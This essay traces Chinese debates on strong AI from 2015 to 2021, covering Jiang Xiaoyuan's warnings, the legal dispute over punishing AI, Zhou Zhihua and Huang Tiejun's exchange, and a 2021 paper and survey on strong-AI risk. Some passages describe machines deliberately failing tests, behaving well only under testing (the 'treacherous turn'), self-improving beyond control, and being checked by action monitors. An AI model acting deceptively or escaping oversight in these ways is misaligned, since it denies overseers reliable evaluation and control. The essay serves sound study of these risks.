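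William Wang's points about the technology of 2015 have not held up well. He wrote that speech recognition failed with strong regional accents and that translation from Chinese into English was poor. He illustrated what he expected of the next ten years with a photograph of a sign that read "Translate server error" where the translation should have been. Two years later, Yu Hai, the Fudan sociologist who dismissed Harari's prediction, told an audience in Shanghai that AI could translate quickly and accurately, even from accented speech. Wang also wrote that deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, had made no breakthrough in reasoning, logic or planning. This was fair in 2015, but systems built on deep learning now do all of these well.

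One of his examples is still more relevant than the others. He quoted Eduard Hovy, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, who asked how a computer should represent the meaning of "buy" in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car". A chatbot can now explain the word at any length, but progress on the other tasks has not answered Searle's question of whether it understands the word.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan's warning

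Two months before William Wang's article, the historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan used the same scale to argue that AI was cause for alarm. Jiang headed an institute for the history of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and had helped translate a collection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*. In an article for 文汇报, later reprinted as *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), Liu Liyuan (2015) quoted him as saying that the step from weak to strong AI might take decades, and that the step from strong to super AI would take two to thirty years. He thought people might lose control at the strong stage and would lose it completely at the super stage.

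The figures of two and thirty years match the survey in Urban's essay, which was circulating on WeChat at the time. If they came from there, their meaning was different in Jiang's version, where they became the shortest and longest predictions. Experts in the survey had estimated how likely the change was within two years and within thirty. The median expert thought it unlikely within two years and left a one-in-four chance that it would take more than thirty years or never happen.

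Jiang's main argument, which did not depend on the figures, was that a machine built to imitate humans could surpass them. Many people thought this impossible, but he replied that no theorem prevents a creation from exceeding its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He called AI and biological engineering the two most dangerous things that people were doing.

Jiang also described a board-game program on his own computer that learned from expert games on the internet. It usually beat him, but when he tried a Ming dynasty line of play that was missing from its database, his win rate rose from under 20% to 70%. A programmer could have added a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang would be frightened if a program came up with such a rule by itself. He admitted that there was no evidence of this yet, but thought that people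 might not notice when it happened. He suggested that machines planning a rebellion would agree among themselves to fail the Turing test.

Two people in the same article disagreed with Jiang. Li Jie, who directed a research centre at the University of Cincinnati, said that AI learns only inside its program and that software cannot think for itself, since people have to write it. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's university with a background in computing, said that people decide with feeling and will as well as knowledge, and that nobody knew how to turn these into an algorithm. According to Chen, even the most optimistic computer scientists expected AI to match only a single person's intellect during this century. But Chen shared part of Jiang's worry, because human knowledge contains many conflicting values and nobody could control which of them a machine would pick up.

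Li Jie was right that people write the software, but this limits a learning program less than he supposed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, became stronger than its predecessors by playing against itself, without using any human games. It therefore avoided the kind of weakness Jiang had exploited, a dependence on recorded games. Its designers had still chosen both the goal of winning and the method of learning, so it did not meet his condition for alarm.

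Jiang returned to the subject at the 2017 discussion that 文汇报 printed, where he compared developing AI to raising a tiger. He said people kept insisting that the tiger was still small and far from eating anyone, but he thought it more reasonable to consider the danger before deciding whether to keep one. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, answered that as long as a risk was small or controllable, researchers thought mostly about whether the technology was challenging and feasible. Wei did suggest a legal limit, like the one on human cloning, at the point where machines began to simulate human consciousness. Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist, expected every country to invest heavily in conscious robots.

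Lin also argued that if China stopped, American and British scientists would carry on, and China would be as weak as it had been a century earlier. Jiang partly conceded, placing AI among the controversial technologies that a country currently has no choice but to develop. He said that China should approach military AI in the spirit of its old programme to build nuclear weapons and satellites, but he still thought that some technologies should be stopped at the source. A country can believe that AI is dangerous and build it anyway, so heavy investment alone is poor evidence that a government or its advisers think the danger is imaginary.

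### Bostrom in Chinese, and AlphaGo

In 2015, CITIC Press published Zhang Tiwei and Zhang Yuqing's Chinese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a more careful argument than Urban's, with 超级智能 as the main title. Bostrom was less certain about dates than Kurzweil. In Urban's summary, Bostrom thought superintelligence could come soon or take much longer, and could lead either to human extinction or to the human species never dying out.

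The translation made Bostrom's definition available to Chinese scholars. The criminal lawyer Ye Liangfang cites it to describe intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in many general areas of cognition. But Ye applies the definition to 超人工智能 (super AI), the term from the popular scale, and treats super AI as a subdivision of strong AI. In discussing the idea that machines will take control, Ye argues against Kurzweil, whom he calls its true originator.

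In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. 科技导报 (Science & Technology Review), a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, then printed opposite views in successive issues on where AlphaGo belonged on the scale of weak, strong and super AI. The first paper, *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives", 2016), defined the singularity as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a stronger program. It argued that deep learning had already approached or passed this point, and that AlphaGo was a new species that could go on evolving by itself. But AlphaGo learned by adjusting the strengths of connections in a network that engineers had designed, and in 2016 DeepMind's staff still did the separate work of producing a more capable successor.

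In the next issue, Zhu Yehua (2016) reported the more sober view of Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, in *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* ("The age of 'weak AI+' is here"). Deng divided intelligence into perceiving, thinking and creating. He said machines now rivalled people at recognising objects and speech, but research on thinking was progressing slowly and research on creative insight had not begun. AlphaGo's victory showed the advantage of learning from tens of millions of games, but Deng did not regard it as a step towards machines that surpass people in general. He thought strong AI was still very far off and that nobody needed to fear it.

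"Weak AI+" echoes "Internet Plus" (互联网+), the government's slogan for spreading the internet through the rest of the economy. Deng, who had built three driverless test cars since 2009, wanted China to spread AI that performs particular tasks in the same way. He treated this weak AI as a business opportunity and strong AI as a distraction from it. He thought China might overtake its rivals in this wave, and that Chinese and American technology were advancing without a generational gap for perhaps the first time.

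AlphaGo fitted the scale badly because it was far above human level at Go but could do nothing else, so it was weak in breadth and super in performance. The scale works best when a machine's abilities rise more or less together, and they often don't. A year later, after AlphaGo had also beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the same journal's *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Will AI threaten humanity? Two polar views") still described opinion as split between two extremes. It reported a third kind of worry from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the greatest threat was AI's effect on the world economy and the balance of power between countries.

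### Liu Xianquan's case for punishing strong AI

Many criminal lawyers took up the scale after the national AI plan of 2017. The best-known advocate of holding machines responsible was Liu Xianquan, of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In an article from early 2019, Liu described three eras: ordinary robots yesterday, weak AI today and strong AI tomorrow. The article appeared in Japanese two years later as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI").

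An ordinary robot, such as a cash machine, cannot learn. Weak AI can learn but acts within its program, while strong AI decides and acts under its own consciousness and will. Liu Xianquan gave rough proportions for how much of the "human" each contains, without explaining how to measure them: 10 to 30% for a cash machine, 50 to 70% for weak AI, and 90% or more for strong AI.

Liu Xianquan credited the term strong AI to Searle, and his definition restores the requirement of a mind, which the popular scale had left out. But he kept the scale's idea that AI progresses through levels as its ability grows. He argued that ability accumulates until a change in quantity becomes a change in quality, an old formula of dialectical materialism, and that the machine then has a will. This is the weakest step in his argument. A better driving program makes fewer mistakes, but that doesn't imply that it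 will eventually develop a will.

His rules for weak AI are conventional. If someone designs a robot to commit crimes, the designer is guilty, and so is a user who knows what it is for. If a designer or user breaks a legal duty of care and serious harm follows, that person commits a crime of negligence. If the harm came from the limits of the technology and nobody could have foreseen it, it was an accident and nobody is guilty.

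Liu Xianquan argued that a strong AI would be an offender in its own right if it seriously harmed society by acting outside its program. Under criminal law, an offender must be able to recognise what an act means and control whether to do it. Liu thought a strong AI could do both, because it would have electronic eyes and ears, legal and moral norms in its program, and a will of its own. He also compared strong AI to companies, which Chinese criminal law has treated as possible offenders since 1997. He saw no reason for a law that can punish companies to exempt strong AI, because a company has no will apart from its members, whereas a strong AI would be an individual and so more like a human being.

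Critics objected that none of China's existing punishments fits a robot, which has no life, liberty or property to lose. Liu Xianquan answered that lawmakers decide what is a crime and then find a punishment for it. They had done this for companies, which they could not imprison but could fine. For a strong AI without a body he proposed three penalties:

- deleting the data it used for the crime, which he compared to cutting off a murderer's hands;
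- modifying its program so that it can act only under human control;
- deleting the program altogether, which would be its death penalty.

A strong AI with a body could have its freedom restricted or removed while people re-educated it by loading in better norms. If that failed, they would destroy it. Robots could also be fined if the law ever allowed them to own property.

The 2004 film *I, Robot*, whose plot Liu Xianquan retells, illustrates how criminal liability could depend on whether an AI is weak or strong. In 2035, household robots have built-in rules against harming people. As they learn, they conclude that human wars will destroy humanity, and they lock people in their homes to protect them. A prosecutor might charge this as unlawful detention. If the robots are weak AI, the manufacturer is guilty only if it broke a legal duty of care, and there is no crime if nobody could have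 foreseen the result. If they are strong AI, the robots are the criminals, because they understood what they were doing and chose to do it. The court could confine them and load in new norms, or have them scrapped if they could not be reformed.

The case depends on whether the robots are weak or strong AI, and the facts fit both. The robots applied a rule in a way the engineers who wrote it had not intended. A lawyer could argue either that they had a will of their own or that the rule was badly written. Liu Xianquan does not say what evidence would settle the question. Acting in ways that nobody programmed cannot be enough to make a robot strong AI, because any system that learns does so, including AlphaGo, which he would class as weak AI.

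Liu Xianquan argued for legislating on strong AI before it exists. If it arrived and lawyers had not prepared, people might lose control of it, whereas preparing for something that never came would only mean needless worry. He preferred the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings to the reassurances of Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, because he thought businessmen want to develop AI free of legal limits. He said less about scientists who disagreed with Hawking but had no such interest.

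### Liu Yanhong's charge of anti-intellectualism

The sharpest attack came later in 2019 from Liu Yanhong, a criminal law scholar at Southeast University in Nanjing. Her paper *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal studies") used 反智化 for research that goes against common sense. She thought many researchers in the new field were attaching the label "AI" to any legal topic to get published and cited.

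Liu Yanhong's first examples were machines that are not intelligent at all. Legal scholars often began from a 2015 accident in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany. She pointed out that this robot was an ordinary automatic machine, and that by the same reasoning lawyers should have taken up AI when tractors first injured farmers. Others had treated theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China had had cash machines since 1987. This criticism applies less clearly to Liu Xianquan, who classed the cash machine as an ordinary robot and kept it apart from AI. But he did begin his account of how machines become more human with the cash machine, which makes the later stages seem like a continuation of it when they may not be.

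She was also scathing about Sophia, a humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017. Several lawyers, including Liu Xianquan, had cited this as a precedent for treating robots as legal persons. Liu Yanhong called it a publicity stunt by a country where women still had limited rights, and quoted Kai-Fu Lee's view that it insulted humanity. She was plainly right on this point, because Sophia was little more than a puppet that could make facial expressions, and a government's decision to give it citizenship is not evidence about what strong AI would be like.

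Her deeper objection was that the penalties would not punish a machine. In the standard Chinese account, punishment condemns an offender and inflicts pain or loss. Repair shops delete data, change programs and scrap devices every day without convicting the device. A machine that cannot suffer loses nothing by these measures, and she wrote that in this respect it is below an ant. In the case from *I, Robot*, an engineer would reprogram the robots as soon as possible, and a guilty verdict would add nothing to the repair.

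Ye had made a similar argument a few months earlier, drawing more on history. Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Anselm von Feuerbach both held that punishment deters by outweighing the pleasure of a crime with pain, and a machine feels neither. Ye recalled that a church court in Autun, France, tried rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop, and thought that trying robots would be a return to that kind of law. He also answered the argument that AI could be punished because companies can be. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who can feel the loss and change how they run the business. A strong AI acting on its own will would have no such people behind it to deter.

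This is a good answer to the wager's case for new punishments, but it does not show that strong AI will never exist, which Ye also tried to prove. He argued that there was no path, in theory or in practice, to a machine that learns something new instead of copying what people already know. AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved, so this argument was wrong, but the argument about pain does not depend on it.

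Liu Yanhong mocked the wager by asking whether lawyers should also write rules for aliens and Iron Man. The comparison is hasty because, unlike aliens, human-level AI was something well-funded companies were trying to build. She gave a much better reply when she asked why a strong AI that was cleverer than people and had a will of its own would submit to a code that lawyers wrote in 2019. She suggested that by then the AI might be considering how to make laws for humans.

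She meant this as a reason to stop speculating, but it is also a reason to take loss of control seriously, because it means the threat of punishment would be useless against the machines people would have most cause to fear. A law could help only if it applied earlier, to the people who build and release such systems.

### What the dispute settled

Ye observed that both camps held people responsible for the acts of existing systems, or weak AI, and that opponents of machine liability often won arguments by talking about weak AI when the other side meant strong AI. Nobody showed that a strong AI would have a will, or that it could not have one. The critics showed that unless the machine could suffer, the proposed penalties would work as repairs or safety measures, not as punishments.

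The argument continued after ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of criminal capacity"), a 2024 article, still classes ChatGPT as weak AI. Against the sceptics, it argues that a system's lack of a life, a human brain or a suitable punishment does not prove that it can never be responsible. It adds that a system may be subject to moral law as well as natural law, as people are, and so may have free will. The first claim is fair, but the second asserts only a possibility, and Liu Yanhong's question about pain remains open. Sun Jianwei (2026) reports in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How law journals respond to digital law") that research on digital law is still often called anti-intellectual, the label Liu used.

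Weak AI posed the harder problem. A system with no will of its own may cause serious harm that neither its designer nor its user could have foreseen, and under Liu Xianquan's rules this is an accident for which nobody is liable. Such cases are likely to become more common as systems learn more on their own. *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Assessing AI in criminal law through compliance"), by Yu Chong of the China University of Political Science and Law, addresses such cases. It dismisses the debate over robot offenders as "science-fiction criminal law" and argues that the law should judge developers' conduct instead. Under Yu's proposal, companies would have to make their algorithms explainable and their data open to inspection in advance, so that a court could trace a bad decision to a human fault.

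## Chinese computer scientists on whether strong AI can and should be built, 2018 to 2021

Computer scientists debated whether anyone should build strong AI (强人工智能), while lawyers debated how to punish it. The China Computer Federation's magazine, which had printed William Wang's attack on the singularity, published both sides of the computer scientists' debate in early 2018. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote *关于强人工智能* ("On strong AI") for the first issue of the year. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, replied in the second issue with *也谈强人工智能* ("More on strong AI"). The term here means a machine with human-level general ability, though the debate repeatedly turned to consciousness.

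### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

Zhou argued that researchers were not heading towards strong AI and should not try to build it. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the essay as saying that recent progress had come from AI built for particular tasks, and that mainstream academics did not treat strong AI as a goal and advised against active research on it because of various concerns. Zhou's opponent Huang co-wrote this summary, but it agrees with what Zhou said later.

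Zhou returned to the subject in a discussion among seven Chinese scientists, which Zhao Weijie (2022) wrote up as *Inspired, but not mimicking* for National Science Review. The chairman, computer scientist Lin Huimin, asked whether AI needed consciousness and emotion. Zhou replied that computer scientists wanted intelligent tools that obey and help people. He saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey humans or even replace them on the planet.

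Zhou rejected strong AI partly because he thought it could be dangerous. His scepticism differed from that of Deng Zhidong, who had said in 2016 that strong AI was too far off for anyone to fear. A Chinese scientist who dismisses strong AI as a research goal may therefore be more worried about it than one who wants to build it.

Zhou holds that strong AI cannot be built and that it should not be built. Neither claim depends on the other. The advice against building it matters only if the first claim is wrong, so someone who is unsure about the first claim can sensibly hold both.

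Zhou explained the preference for tools by comparing AI with aircraft. Birds inspired people to build flying machines, but aircraft work very differently from birds, and nobody demands that they fly the same way. This is a good reason not to copy the brain, but a poor one to expect that machines will remain tools, because aircraft also fly much faster and higher than birds. A machine could likewise surpass human intelligence without resembling an organism, even if its designers never meant to create one.

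Tan Tieniu, a senior scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, agreed with Zhou and went further. Tan accepted that one AI system could do many tasks, but thought a system that reproduced human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary". He thought it should not be a major research direction because specialised algorithms were sufficient and convenient. He thus distinguished between the two meanings that translators find in 通用人工智能 (general AI), multi-purpose software and AI that matches people.

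The psychologist Fu Xiaolan objected that AI agents would sometimes need self-consciousness. Fu argued that machines would have to recognise emotions and respond to them properly if people wanted them to join human society as counterparts. Zhou answered that algorithms could already make people feel they were dealing with an emotional agent, but only by exhibiting emotion in their behaviour. That answer fits Searle's view. It also addresses Fu's practical concern, because an assistant that responds well to a distressed person may be useful whether or not it feels anything.

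Two neuroscientists tried to make the question more precise. He Sheng suggested first finding out which mental functions depend on consciousness, because no one could say what a machine would gain from it without knowing that. Gu Yong pointed to a robotic arm at Columbia University that learned a model of itself by moving randomly. The arm could then pick up balls and drop them into a cup without feedback, and when the researchers altered it, it learned a new model. Gu compared this to a baby discovering its own arms. If that counts as self-awareness, it is a kind engineers can build and test, and it doesn't obviously make a robot disobedient.

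### Huang Tiejun's plan to copy the brain

Huang thought humanity would not remain satisfied with weak AI. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of his reply to Zhou, he said that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence and that the deepest scientific problems, including the mystery of consciousness, remained unsolved. These unsolved problems are a reason to do the research. His prediction that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence, even if correct, doesn't show that any particular laboratory should take part. It does suggest that one laboratory would achieve little by abstaining, an argument Lin Longnian had made about China as a whole in 2017.

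Huang proposed building a different kind of computer for strong AI. *Brain-Like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) starts from the theoretical limits of classical computers, including the von Neumann design, in which a processor works on data held in a separate memory. A brain-like machine, or neurocomputer, would instead follow the structure of a biological nervous system and send signals as brief pulses, as neurons do. In 2021, Huang and six co-authors suggested that scientists might analyse human and animal brains in enough detail within twenty years to design such a machine, which could serve as the hardware for strong AI.

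This was not a fringe interest, since the national AI plan of 2017 called for research on brain-like perception, learning, memory and control. A scientist could therefore pursue much of Huang's programme under official headings that did not mention strong AI.

Zhou doubted the goal of strong AI and also the method of imitating the brain. He accepted that brain science had helped before, since almost all deep networks still use a 1943 model of the neuron. But researchers had been trying to imitate the brain's pulses for half a century, with very limited success in algorithms. The breakthrough in deep learning came from a computational trick. Until 2005 nobody knew how to train a network with more than about five layers, because the signal used to correct its errors faded as it passed back through the layers. Researchers then solved this by training one layer at a time before refining the whole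 network. Zhou concluded that neuroscience can suggest what to attempt, but that researchers usually find the means in mathematics and engineering.

The neuroscientists in the discussion were also more cautious than Huang about timing. Lin asked whether a machine that scanned all of a person's neurons could read what the person knew. Gu replied that the brain has 86 billion neurons, each with up to 1,000 connections, and did not expect anyone to map them all within 50 or 100 years. He Sheng thought reading knowledge this way might be impossible even in theory, because scientists with a complete map of a zebrafish's brain would still not know what the fish remembers.

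Gu's objection is serious for Huang's project, though Huang may not need every connection in one person's brain. He Sheng's objection is weaker here, since people can copy a thing without understanding it. If an engineer reproduced the brain's structure accurately enough, the copy might work even if nobody could say where it stored a particular memory. The drawback would be that its makers could not explain how it worked.

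Later developments supported Zhou on the method but weakened the other half of his case, that mainstream machine learning was producing only specialised tools. The systems that have come closest to general ability are large language models, which run on conventional chips and owe little to detailed maps of the brain. They also grew out of mainstream machine learning.

### Whether computers can create anything

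Lin had a more basic reason for doubt. He said that computers do only what people instruct them to do, and that AlphaGo was a product of its programmers' creativity. He also cited a mathematical result that no computer can automatically generate programs from arbitrary requirements, and inferred from it that only humans can write programs.

The inference doesn't follow. The result rules out a method that can meet every possible requirement, but no human programmer can do that either. It leaves open how many ordinary programs a machine could write, and AI systems now write a great many from descriptions in everyday language.

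The self-taught AlphaGo Zero also counts against Lin's claim, because it found moves that no person had thought of. Later in the discussion, Gu cited the program as an example of intelligence that works differently from the human brain and might help scientists understand the brain by comparison. Lin's comments on the program were better than his original argument. A Go board has 361 points and more possible positions than any computer could search, but a personal computer can work out who has won a finished game almost instantly. The program could therefore play itself, keep the winner's strategies and discard the loser's. Lin thought this would work for very few problems. He was right that the method needs a quick way to check success, but he underestimated how many problems have one. A computer can also run a program against tests or check a formal proof line by line, and AI has since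 advanced quickly in programming and mathematics.

A third group of scientists wanted AI to get closer to human thought without copying the brain. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), Zhang Bo and colleagues (2020), of Tsinghua University, described two rival traditions, a first generation of AI that reasoned with symbols and rules and a second that learned with neural networks. They argued that each simulates only one side of the mind and that neither could reach real human intelligence alone, so a third generation would have to combine them. They also wanted it to be explainable, robust and safe. Neural networks have since advanced a great deal without symbolic methods, though many AI systems now use calculators, proof checkers and other symbolic tools, which combines the two traditions more loosely than Zhang Bo's group intended.

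### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, issued the Beijing AI Principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance joined in issuing them. The English version encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence".

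These were prominent institutions, and most of them depend on public money. But BAAI cannot regulate anyone, and its principles, unlike a State Council plan, did not commit the government to anything. A national expert committee issued separate governance principles the following month. The Beijing text is best grouped with the work of university think tanks, as evidence that state-backed scientists could openly discuss superintelligence in 2019 and ask for research on its dangers.

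### The 2021 article on the risks of strong AI

Huang, who became BAAI's dean, discussed the dangers of strong AI in the article he wrote with Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and four others at Peking University. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state institution that advises the government, funded the work as part of a consultancy project on AI security and on technology under China's own control. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. People with access to China's leaders were evidently writing about the risks of strong AI before ChatGPT, though the funding and Gao's lecture do not make the article a statement of policy.

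Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources. The first is that people cannot explain what the models do. If a machine diagnoses patients and nobody knows which factors it considers, doctors can only estimate its reliability from statistics, and cannot rule out that something irrelevant is influencing it. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The examples are a European rocket that failed because a number had too many digits for its hardware to hold, and a "flash crash" in which a wrong assumption wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares. Both support the point that software can do great damage without being intelligent.

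The third source is the "uncontrollability" of autonomous consciousness. People may control the first version of a strong AI, but the machine could then redesign itself and set off the intelligence explosion that Urban's essay had popularized. This would require only skill at improving programs, not consciousness. Engineers who follow the article's heading would therefore look for consciousness, which they cannot measure, when they could watch directly for self-improvement.

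To assess the risks, the article looks at capability, motive and behaviour:

- For capability, it borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape in which the height of the ground shows how hard a task is for computers and a rising sea shows what they can already do. The critical moment comes when the water reaches the task of designing AI.
- For motive, it asks whether a machine that has surpassed people in every ability, and is conscious, would go on obeying them. While AI is weak and under control, the authors see no need to worry about this.
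- For behaviour, it treats people as employers and the AI as an agent whose interests may differ from theirs. A clever agent can adapt its strategy to the situation, so good conduct in early tests does not show that it will be reliable later.

The last point is the most important because it undermines the obvious way of checking the other two. If a machine can behave well only while it is being tested, people learn little from testing its motives. Bostrom called this problem the "treacherous turn", and Liu and colleagues cite him for it. They don't provide thresholds or measurements, so their assessment system amounts to a list of questions.

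As a first defence, the authors propose that researchers study the brain and the mathematics of deep learning to make models easier to explain, and standardise model designs, training methods, data and safety guarantees. Because nobody can reliably read a network's values from its code, the authors would put explicit rules on its actions instead. A separate monitoring system would judge whether each action fitted the permitted values and interrupt the machine if it did not.

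For the stage when people use strong AI, the authors also propose choosing its motives in advance. They take four methods from Bostrom. Designers could write rules or goals directly, limit the machine's ambitions, start from an agent with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the machine works out the right standards for itself. The authors acknowledge difficulties with these methods. A rule against harming humans must define "harm" and "human". A machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. An agent with good motives could lose them as it grew more intelligent.

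The authors then consider giving the machine human values through evolution or by rewarding it as it learns. People acquired their values through a long evolution adapted to the structure of their brains, so the authors suggest that only whole-brain emulation could reproduce the mechanism. This brings them back to Huang's research programme. Emulation would not necessarily solve the problem, though, since a faithful copy of a human brain might be cruel and ambitious as well as kind.

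The conclusion is surprisingly stark for a paper from an official consultancy project. It says that if AI improves itself explosively after reaching a certain level, the result will by default be catastrophic, and that people should design a controlled explosion instead. It also says that strong AI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. This conflicts with much of the paper, which predicts that strong AI will develop itself and recommends research on machines that learn how to learn. A system restricted in this way would be safer, but it would hardly be strong AI as the paper describes it.

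They also complain that Chinese universities and companies focus more on developing AI than on making strong AI safe, and that China is behind other countries in safety research. They recommend international cooperation and training more specialists, among other measures, but do not suggest stopping development.

### One article with two names for its subject

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* has 强人工智能 in its Chinese title for "Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese abstract puts "AGI" in brackets after 强人工智能, so the paper plainly uses the two terms as equivalents. The reference list in the English edition translates the titles from the 2018 exchange in the same way. Zhou's title becomes "Views on artificial general intelligence" and Huang's becomes "Different views on artificial general intelligence".

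"AGI" is therefore a correct translation here, but it doesn't show which Chinese term was used, since "AGI" in a Chinese author's English may stand for either 强人工智能 or 通用人工智能. 通用人工智能 can refer to versatile software, whereas 强人工智能 at least suggests something much stronger than present-day tools. Translating the latter as "strong AI" keeps the distinction but may make English readers think of Searle.

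Liu and colleagues first define their subject by versatility, as systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. They then say that the concept emphasises consciousness, values and a view of the world, and they imagine a "machine with a soul". Their short definition includes both multi-purpose software and Searle's machine with a mind, so a translator cannot settle the meaning from the term alone and has to look at how the paper describes it.

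The same problem affects word counts. A title search of Chinese journals for 通用人工智能 could miss Zhou's essay, Huang's reply and the 2021 article. A search of state documents for 强人工智能 would understate how much officials discuss the subject, because they usually call it 通用人工智能.

The title's other key word, 安全 (ānquán), is also broader in Chinese, covering both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). Readers may take "Security Risks" in the English title to mean hacking, which the article does discuss, but much of it is about machines that escape control without outside help.

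### Zeng and Sun's survey

In 2021 Zeng Yi, who later became known for warning about superintelligence, surveyed a much larger group. Zeng and Sun, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report the results of a 13-question survey that was open from 18 May to 14 July. They received 1,049 responses, of which 1,032 were valid. About 14% of the participants were AI scholars, 15% worked in AI development, 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations.

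The survey used strong AI in yet another sense, to cover both general AI and superintelligence. Zeng and Sun defined general AI as autonomous AI that can do everything people can, and superintelligence as general AI that surpasses people in all aspects of intelligence. Their definitions do not mention consciousness, but some participants argued that strong AI was impossible because machines could not have consciousness or emotions. Zeng included consciousness when he described superintelligence for China Daily five years later.

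Most participants thought strong AI was possible, including more than 76% of those in AI research and development. Zeng and Sun compare this figure with a 2016 American survey in which 75% of 80 distinguished AI researchers thought superintelligence achievable. The figures are close, but the questions differed, since a Chinese participant could say yes while believing that AI could reach only human level.

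Sixty-three participants held honours from BAAI or from one of three national societies for computing, AI and automation. Their answers were much like everyone else's:

| Opinion about strong AI | All participants | Participants with honours |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop it | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69.35% |
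| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | about 69% | 75.81% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are based on 62 answers, or 61 for the question about risk, so one person's answer can change a figure by more than 1.5 percentage points. The difference over existential risk is about two people. Zeng and Sun call the honoured participants' answer on human willingness to coexist clearly higher than average, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so small a group. Among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 35 of 55 (63.64%) favoured development, the lowest share of any profession.

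When describing the risks in their own words, participants most often mentioned loss of control, and some feared that machines would enslave or destroy humanity. Many wrote about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Honoured participants who saw an existential risk suggested that strong AI might become self-aware, compete with people for resources or attack those who did not share its ideology. Asked about the benefits, 73% of all participants answered positively, usually mentioning higher productivity, and 4% saw no benefits, were unsure of them or thought the harms were greater. The rest left the question blank.

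#### Who answered

Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online and shared it on WeChat, in their own feeds and in groups of friends. The four organisations invited the honoured experts separately. People who open such a link are likely to be more interested in strong AI than those who scroll past. That could raise the share of respondents who want it built or, equally, the share who fear it. The participants were mainly young and middle-aged, and many presumably had some connection to the researchers' circles.

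Collecting a thousand answers does not correct this bias, because a larger sample chosen in the same way has the same bias. The survey therefore cannot show what proportion of Chinese scientists, let alone of the Chinese public, thought strong AI might threaten human existence. But about 700 people said in 2021 that it might, including 44 whom China's leading professional bodies had honoured, so some established Chinese scientists held this view before chatbots made the subject popular.

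Zeng and Sun go further and write that preventing the development of strong AI would go against the majority's views. This is true only of the majority in their survey, who could be wrong about what is safe. Their other recommendations do not depend on the survey results. They want research on ethics to begin before strong AI arrives, because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready in time. They also say no country should use strong AI for weapons or to bully the weak.

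#### Wanting it built and fearing it

Since 77.13% of participants favoured developing strong AI and 68.41% saw it as an existential risk, at least 45.5% must have held both views. The overlap could be as high as 68.41%. A majority probably held both views, but the published totals do not prove it. At least 37% thought that strong AI posed an existential risk and that it could coexist harmoniously with humans.

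These people's answers may have been consistent. Participants were not asked how large the risk was, so someone who put it at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two would both answer yes. A person might accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for more productive work or better protection from natural disasters, two benefits participants listed. The question about development also left out timing and conditions, and some supporters may have meant that people should build strong AI only after learning to control it.

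The survey's definition of strong AI offers another explanation. It included both human-level AI and superintelligence, so a participant could favour the first and fear the second. Separate questions about each would have shown how many participants wanted to stop at the human level, which would have been the survey's most useful finding for policymakers.

#### When they expected it

The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Most participants did not expect it within ten years. Zeng and Sun report that 89.08% of participants, and 87.88% of those in AI, chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. This total includes every date offered, so it shows only that about nine in ten participants picked a date, not that they expected strong AI by 2120.

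The two researchers also compare the total with a foreign survey whose 90% figures were about 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for robotics experts, and infer that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later. The comparison fails because "after 2120" has no upper limit, and some participants may even have chosen it as a polite way of saying never. More than 76% of participants in AI said strong AI was possible, yet nearly 88% gave a date, so a few who did not think it possible may have chosen one anyway.

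The honoured experts also answered a question about which animal, at most, autonomous AI could match by 2030. Of 62 respondents, 13 chose the fruit fly, 10 the rat, and 5 each the marmoset, the zebrafish and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Three chose humans. Seventeen thought autonomous AI would not exist by then, and four thought it was impossible.

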